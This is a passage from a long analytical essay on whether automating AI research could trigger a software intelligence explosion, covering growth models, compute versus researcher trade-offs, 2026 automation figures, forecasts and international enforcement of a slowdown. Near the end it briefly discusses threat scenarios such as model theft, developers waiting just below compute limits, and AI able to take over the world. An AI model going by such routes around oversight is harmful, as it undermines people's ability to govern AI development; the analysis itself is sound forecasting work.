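growth rate of S = E^λ / S^β.

Here S is the level of software, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do with it, and E is the research effort at the time. λ is the parallelization exponent, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

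While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of S then becomes S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

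Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of each. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the chips can run two.

- Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress fizzles out.
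- Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four write the following four and a half in just over a month. Progress accelerates so quickly that the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

No real system could do that, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually. But they see no reason to think those limits are only slightly above the abilities of the first AI system that can automate AI research.

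In both examples, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. β is about 1.6 in the fizzle and 0.6 in the explosion. If λ were 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range for swarms, two researchers would work only 1.4 times as fast as one. Each doubling in the explosion example would then take 6% longer than the last, making it a slow fizzle.

But a low λ doesn't settle the question, because it also affects how researchers estimate β. When software improves at a steady rate, E^λ and S^β must be growing equally fast. It follows that

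λ / β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

This ratio is usually written r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. For example, Eth and Davidson cite evidence that computer algorithms of all kinds improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which makes r about 4. They warn that this estimate is very rough. Such figures already include the effort people wasted by duplicating each other's work, so they would be too high for AI researchers only if AI researchers worked together less well than people do.

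### What past progress implies

Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates of r for five kinds of algorithm, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They consider image recognition the most relevant, with an estimate of 1.4 and a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these estimates miss, including better prompting and entirely new abilities, they put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

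They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because developers had more and more chips throughout the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have come from the chips rather than the researchers. This range spans 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, but they consider a software explosion at least "decently likely".

Software could improve a great deal even if each doubling took longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as effective in under a year. That gain is two thirds as large as the growth in the world's chip stock that present sales trends would bring by the end of 2030. Whether today's chips are enough may depend more on a gain of this size than on whether the acceleration would continue.

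The number of chips could still be a serious limit at first. The first AI systems able to automate the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Eth and Davidson calculate that, in that case, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people until they needed less computation to run.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more confident case. Its authors include scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson, so the two analyses are not independent. It takes central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three fields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

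Naam criticises this forecast for assuming that doubling research labour speeds up progress 2.6-fold (a λ of about 1.4). Twice as many copies of the same researcher seem unlikely to achieve more than twice as much, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may duplicate each other's work.

The objection affects the speed of an explosion more than whether one happens, which depends only on r. For a given r and starting pace, the modeled time to reach a tenfold pace is inversely proportional to λ. With a λ of 0.6 instead of 1.4, it would take about three and a half years rather than one and a half. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but governments and companies would have more time to respond.

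### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers have to share the same computing power for experiments. How much they speed up progress then depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

Suppose that research effort depends on thinking, T, and experiments, X, and that each equals 1 today. If they replace each other easily, the formula might be

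effort = (½√T + ½√X)².

If they replace each other poorly, it might be

effort = 2 / (1/T + 1/X).

If thinking increases a million-fold and experiments stay the same, research effort rises about 250,000-fold under the first formula but doesn't quite double under the second. In the second case, no amount of further thinking would double it.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which kind of formula fits AI research by studying how the relative prices of researchers and computing affected how much of each AI companies used. When they counted all the computing used for research, their analysis implied that thinking can largely replace experiments, but when they allowed for the growing size of leading models, it implied that thinking can't. As Chan and colleagues describe the result, a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest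 training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

The two versions differ on whether small experiments are informative about large models. Some evidence suggests they are, since OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson also point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

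But predicting how well a known method will work in a larger model is easier than finding a new one. Some methods may have no visible effect in a small model, and then even the most careful analysis would not reveal their value.

Eth and Davidson discuss training time as the other main obstacle. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until it has finished training. They say developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still train with ten times the effective compute. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the need to train new models delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can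 go.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
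| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | Like those at a fast-growing AI company | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that if having much less labour slows progress that much, having much more should speed it up by a similar amount. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks chips would hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why the benefit of more labour should level off at just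 the amount companies happen to have now.

One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced the two. A wheat farmer who loses 99% of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual amount of water hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and extra computing power remained useful throughout.

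A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't even finish an ordinary training run in its week. It would do badly mainly because present methods suit a different balance of people and chips. If AI research had always been short of labour, developers would have found methods that suited SlowCorp better, and nobody can say how well it would have done with them. This is a serious problem for the argument, which relies on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp.

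Another commenter thinks AI research depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, not on total computing power. That number may have grown little since 2012, because the leading models grew too. If so, the huge growth in computing since then isn't evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Developers do often find that ideas which worked in small models fail in large ones. A third commenter guesses that developers usually test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the computing power that the final model will use.

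Someone in the same discussion replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. If it planned a training run a thousandth of the usual size, it could do many experiments close to that size. It would give up the equivalent of about four years of progress in algorithms, which might be worthwhile if its research went many times faster. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that this was plausible.

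Even if Greenblatt is right, AutomatedCorp is a large operation. It has the equivalent of 10 million AI researchers working at human speed, and running them and their experiments would take chips with nearly seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. The thought experiment is about whether a developer needs a growing supply of chips, so it doesn't show whether a small supply would be enough.

### A ceiling on parallel research

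The growth model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are four or four billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

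He proposes that useful research effort equals either the number of researchers, adjusted for ability, or the most researchers that current methods can keep usefully busy at once, whichever is smaller. Better methods raise the second number. For instance, a simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has. That could change if AI made researchers abundant. He distinguishes three cases, which the paper-writing example can illustrate. In the accelerating case, the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before.

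- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, it makes no difference. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, but still fast enough, there is a slower explosion. With room for 1.8 times as many researchers after each doubling, every doubling takes 83% as long as the last.
- If the ceiling rises just fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of research, progress is steady. With room for 1.5 times as many researchers, every doubling takes the same time.

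So an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion. We also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, which economists have barely studied.

Nobody can remove the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, even with one bit for each, would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Some experiments and calculations also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

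AI researchers could still have a much higher ceiling than people, because they can share code and results without years of training. But they are currently very alike, and Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers will one day be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

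He suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves. If the time weren't fixed, nobody could tell whether progress had slowed because the group was too large or because the easy improvements had run out.

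Wang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing one team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten. The single large team did worse, which suggests that adding agents to a badly organised group can stop helping well before it reaches 100, and that splitting the group into smaller teams can raise that limit without any new technology.

### Whether superintelligence needs contact with the world

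Chips and researchers might also not be enough. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't think this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects an isolated AI that uses tests to improve itself to become very good at the tests and not much better at anything else.

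Reed argues that AI models become good at what they can practise. Programming suits them because programmers leave behind the work itself, as code. For most other jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. Training a model on such material is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He thinks better learning algorithms wouldn't help, because the data they would need don't exist.

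Simulations wouldn't solve the problem either, he argues, because their designers can't check them against a world they can't access. Even in programming, automatic tests can mislead. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench. Other information exists only once people act. For example, no simulator can show which of two products customers would prefer if the customers don't know until they see them. He concludes that superintelligence will need slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

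One objection is that a superintelligence would only need to be extremely good at learning, because it could be deployed with little experience and quickly gain the rest. Reed answers that developers couldn't tell which learning method was best without varied, real problems to test the methods on. This seems too pessimistic, since people spend most of their first twenty years on exercises that somebody made up for them, and many then learn a demanding job within a few years.

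Ord takes a more moderate view. He told Wiblin that an AI could become extraordinarily intelligent in a data centre and still resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, whom nobody would make chief executive of Apple. He estimates that the AI might take between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten that time by pooling their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

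Which of them is right partly depends on whether superintelligence means being able to learn any cognitive work or already being able to do it. If it means already being able to do it, Reed and Ord make a good case that chips alone will not be enough. Developers also need time and access, but they are already getting a lot of both. Businesses use AI agents for many kinds of work, and some businesses will share the results with developers. This experience could accumulate while AI research is still being automated, so the delay after an intelligence explosion might be short.

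Cunningham and colleagues allow for this problem by separating the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities speed up the next round of research, so an explosion could happen in algorithms, and perhaps in mathematics and programming, while other abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

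AI took over a large share of the work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

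AI can do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If AI's share reached 90%, the research would go at most ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when automation was nearly complete, so modest gains so far are weak evidence about what full automation would do.

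The public record shows no clear acceleration in AI progress yet. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady pace even as AI took over most of the coding. According to Naam, Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, AI's help has mainly offset the growing difficulty of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in step with software. They replace that assumption with two quantities that can be measured before full automation. Their condition for acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

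- r, the return to research effort;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%;
- the percentage by which capabilities rise when the efficiency of algorithms rises by 1%.

They calculate that for AI that improves AI to do without more resources, each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. That is about 60% of the minimum needed, and they find that the feedback loop has been getting stronger.

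They describe the calculation as rough, and the 9% may be too high. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would more than triple research productivity every year. Either engineers are overestimating how much AI helps them, or the growing difficulty of research and the shortage of chips are offsetting that gain.

Naam's estimate is lower. In his September essay on self-improvement, he tentatively puts the loop at only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs. He gives weight to evidence that extra AI activity produces little extra research, including OpenAI's figures on tokens and experiments. He also notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores had suggested.

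Both estimates imply that AI progress in 2026 still depended on more chips and more human work, but they differ on how soon that might change. If the loop is at 60% of the required strength, one or two more improvements like those from coding agents could take it past the threshold. At a tenth of the required strength, it would probably need a new kind of AI researcher that could make the conceptual breakthroughs Naam thinks are missing.

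Passing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts use equal amounts of computing, cutting that part's use to zero would only halve the total. Some algorithms are close to their limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

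Developers will add chips as they improve their software, because better AI brings in revenue to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues show that this revenue loop can help sustain acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. That loop is slower because data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much computing AI companies use to run AI systems that do research, or on how fast that amount is growing. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the progress comes from better software and how much from running it on more chips.

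## Whether a large requirement makes superintelligence unlikely

The argument from large requirements to improbability has four steps:

1. Superintelligence needs a very large number of agents working together.
2. It needs a very large amount of computing power.
3. Both are hard to assemble.
4. Superintelligence is therefore less likely than people who expect it from scaling think.

The first two steps may be true of present methods, but not of every possible method. The third becomes less true each year as chips and algorithms improve. But even if all three were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because it compares the sceptic's estimate with other people's. A large requirement should lower someone's estimate only if they had left it out. Similarly, a builder's £400,000 quote for a house already includes the bricks, so a customer who learns that the house needs 10,000 of them has no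 reason to expect a higher bill.

### What the optimists already assume

Dario Amodei's forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) includes both huge numbers of coordinating agents and vast resources. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can use the training chips to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. Amodei expects clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027, and he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. At those speeds, even 200,000 copies, roughly what a large training cluster might run, would do the work of 2 to 20 million people.

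To lower Amodei's estimate, a critic therefore has to find a mistake in his assumptions, such as how fast clusters will grow or how well millions of copies will cooperate. Pointing out that superintelligence would take a huge data centre full of agents isn't enough. Amodei may be wrong about the date, and he says that continued exponential progress is "not certain".

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid progress, also involves huge numbers of agents. In this scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in March 2027, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because programming is just one part of research and extra programmers bring diminishing returns. By September the company has 300,000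 copies of a better system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Its algorithms then improve at about 50 times the rate without AI, limited by a shortage of chips for experiments, and the company reaches superintelligence in December.

Anyone who accepts Naam's view of swarms will think a fiftyfold speed-up is far too high. The scenario already allows for shrinking returns and scarce chips, so the disagreement is about how quickly the returns shrink. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

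The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, builds the requirement into its main model, which estimates how much effective compute a milestone takes and when a developer will have that much. In August 2026 the group used three measures to estimate the amount needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers: the length of the tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading company's revenue. All three gave similar dates. A higher requirement already makes the model's date later, so discounting its forecast again because superintelligence needs vast resources would count the same obstacle twice.

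Some optimistic arguments leave out part of the requirement. In Eth and Davidson's simplest example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Anyone who bases a date on such a model and then accepts Ord's estimate of how much agents gain from working together should choose a later date.

### Multiplying the odds

The sceptical argument can be written as a calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three conditions has a 50% chance of being met: some developer gets enough computing power, it can run enough agents, and the agents cooperate well enough. Multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%.

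That would be correct if the conditions were independent. But a developer with enough chips to train a very large model can run many copies on the same chips, so once the first condition holds, the chance of the second might be 95%. The same developer can afford to train its agents to cooperate, which might raise the chance of the third to 70%. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 33%.

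This is the chance of success by only one route. Suppose that if it fails, there is a 20% chance that somebody succeeds with a better algorithm and far fewer chips. The total chance is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 47%. That is nearly four times the first estimate, though the chance of getting enough computing power is still 50%.

Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, made this kind of mistake in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. His win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the stages were clearly connected, because a candidate strong enough to survive the first few was likely to survive the rest.

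Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating routes to superintelligence as independent. Genewein and colleagues list four ways to get there from AGI. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. Now suppose all four need continued funding from investors, the chance of that funding is 50%, and each route has a 60% chance of working with it. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49%. A financial crash, a war over Taiwan or an international treaty could block several routes at once.

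### From a requirement to a delay

While resources are growing, a higher requirement usually means a later date. If superintelligence takes M times as much effective compute as a forecaster assumed, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the delay in years is

log M / log g.

The table shows how many years of delay would result from mistakes of several sizes. Growth of 7.5-fold a year is roughly the present rate, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. Growth would be threefold a year if algorithms kept improving at that rate but the number of chips stayed the same.

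| Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement 10 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 1,000,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold | 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17 | 34 |

How much a four-year delay matters depends on the question. Ord breaks down one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance of such AI by January 2029, 35% in the following term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If the requirement turned out to be a thousand times higher and effective compute grew fivefold a year, these chances would all shift about one term later. The chance by January 2033 would drop from 63% to 28%, but the chance by January 2037 only from 76% to 63%. The delay would matter a great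 deal to a government planning for 2032, and much less to someone asking whether such AI will ever exist.

The same formula gives the time needed to reach M times today's level, but only if growth stays constant. Wiblin expects training compute to grow more slowly from about 2030, when AI will already be taking a huge share of the world's new chips and memory. Suppose effective compute grows fivefold a year for four years and 1.5-fold a year after that. The first four years would bring a 625-fold increase, so a thousandfold increase would take a little over five years, compared with 4.3 if growth stayed fivefold. A millionfold increase would take 22 years instead of less than nine.

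A large resource requirement delays superintelligence by a few years if developers can meet it before growth in resources slows, but the delay could be decades if the requirement is far more than they can meet by then. The AI Futures Project cites slower growth in computing power and human labour as one reason its forecasts include a long tail of late dates.

Growth can also continue forever without ever meeting a large requirement. If effective compute grew fivefold in the first year, and each later year's growth factor were the square root of the one before (5, then about 2.2, then about 1.5, and so on), the total increase would approach 25-fold but never exceed it, so a thousandfold requirement would never be met.

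For extremely large requirements, the formula gives unrealistically short times. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4, which growth of 7.5-fold a year would reach in about 16 years. The physical computing in the largest training run would have to grow about three million-fold in that time, and electricity would run short long before then.

A large compute requirement makes superintelligence unlikely only if effective compute stops growing before it reaches the requirement and nobody finds a method that needs much less. Someone can reasonably think superintelligence unlikely for decades if they expect investment to collapse in 2027, algorithms to stop improving soon afterwards and the requirement to be a thousand times what developers have now. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, developers would have enough effective compute to meet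 the same requirement in about six years, even if nobody adds any chips.

If present models need so much computing because they learn far less efficiently than people, they may lack something that more chips wouldn't provide. In that case, the date of superintelligence depends on when somebody has the right idea, which the formula can't predict.

### What the current forecasts predict

Most published forecasts are about AGI or automated AI research, and superintelligence would probably come later. The table lists recent forecasts and the milestone each one is about.

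| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | Their main model sets the effective compute required |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | As above |
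| Wiblin | July 2026 | AI can do all of AI research and development | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 | Expects growth in training compute to slow from about 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Each forecaster decides |
| Ord | 2026 | AI could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | Median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Enough computing to run many copies |

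The AI Futures dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that AI would reach the first milestone before 2029. The dates changed mainly because a METR report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended several trends in different ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for an AI that can replace researchers.

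Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from their report, saying the data could have helped competitors. The estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, and AI does better on those than on messier work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

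Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a possibility. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

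Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Ord's median of 2038 is about a decade later than the AI Futures dates. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Both forecasts were made before the METR report. But even in July, Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out AI reaching his milestone within nine months, although he thought a later date was more likely.

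Metaculus's question defines general AI quite differently. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, which a superintelligence in a data centre might never have to do. The same forecasters expected a weaker kind of general AI, which doesn't have to control a robot, in August 2028.

Ord's milestone is the closest to superintelligence, and he told Wiblin that it lies "somewhere towards" it. He doesn't count the milestone as reached while AI is better than people at many things but there isn't enough computing power to run many copies. His median of 2038 therefore already includes the time needed to build up that computing power, and adding more years for it would count that time twice.

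Forecasts of superintelligence itself are rarer. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report from October 2026, says Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, an estimate he made before the METR report. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion is possible. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and called for far more and better evidence.

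Resources are also only a small part of what forecasters disagree about. Wiblin identifies four questions that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

- How many different skills does an AI need before it can improve itself without people?
- Do present models lack something crucial, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples?
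- Does training on programming and other easily checked work also make models better at messy jobs, such as running a business?
- Would a shortage of chips hold back AI research even if AI did all of it?

Only the last question is about resources, and none is about how many agents a superintelligence needs. The first three questions give better reasons to doubt the early forecasts than the size of the data centres does.

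### Who could build it, and who could stop them

A large requirement has a clearer effect on who could build the first superintelligence. If it takes a gigawatt of power and tens of billions of dollars, only a few companies and governments can try. Others will probably notice the attempt, because a site that size takes about two years to build, shows up in satellite photographs and needs equipment from a few suppliers. If Byrnes is right that a gaming chip would be enough, a small group could do it without anyone knowing.

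This affects the probability because people can decide to stop a project they can see. The AI Futures group deliberately leaves that possibility out of its forecasts, which now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by some date if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance that governments impose a slowdown that delays it past that date. The overall chance is then 35%. If everyone could build superintelligence at home, governments would have almost no way to enforce a slowdown, and the chance would stay near 50%.

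Ord's interview with Wiblin describes several ways to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Chips could report their location and shut down if someone blocked the signal. Inspectors could visit data centres, or both countries could give up equal amounts of computing power. Governments could also restrict the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Ord recalls that during the Cold War, bombers were sawn in half and left on the runway, where the other side could photograph them from above. He suggests that rivals could destroy chips in the same way.

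The AI Futures Project has changed its model to estimate how much a cut in computing power would delay AI. According to Sözcü, the group's plan would use global rules to delay superintelligence until 2040, and would open training and data centres to outside scientists and inspectors.

However, seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. The requirement also keeps shrinking as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a training run that takes a million chips in 2027 would take about 12,000 in 2031 and 17 in 2037. Governments would have to extend a limit on large clusters to smaller and smaller ones, or restrict research on algorithms as well. During a long ban, chips could also accumulate and many developers could wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the ban ended.

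Theft is another way around part of the requirement. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A thief with the model would not have to pay to train it, but would still need a great many chips to run it as a large population of agents.

A visible project may also make rivals speed up. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments both learn what the leading company is building long before it has a superintelligence. China gathers its AI researchers into one national project and steals a model, and the American government decides that slowing down would mean losing to China.
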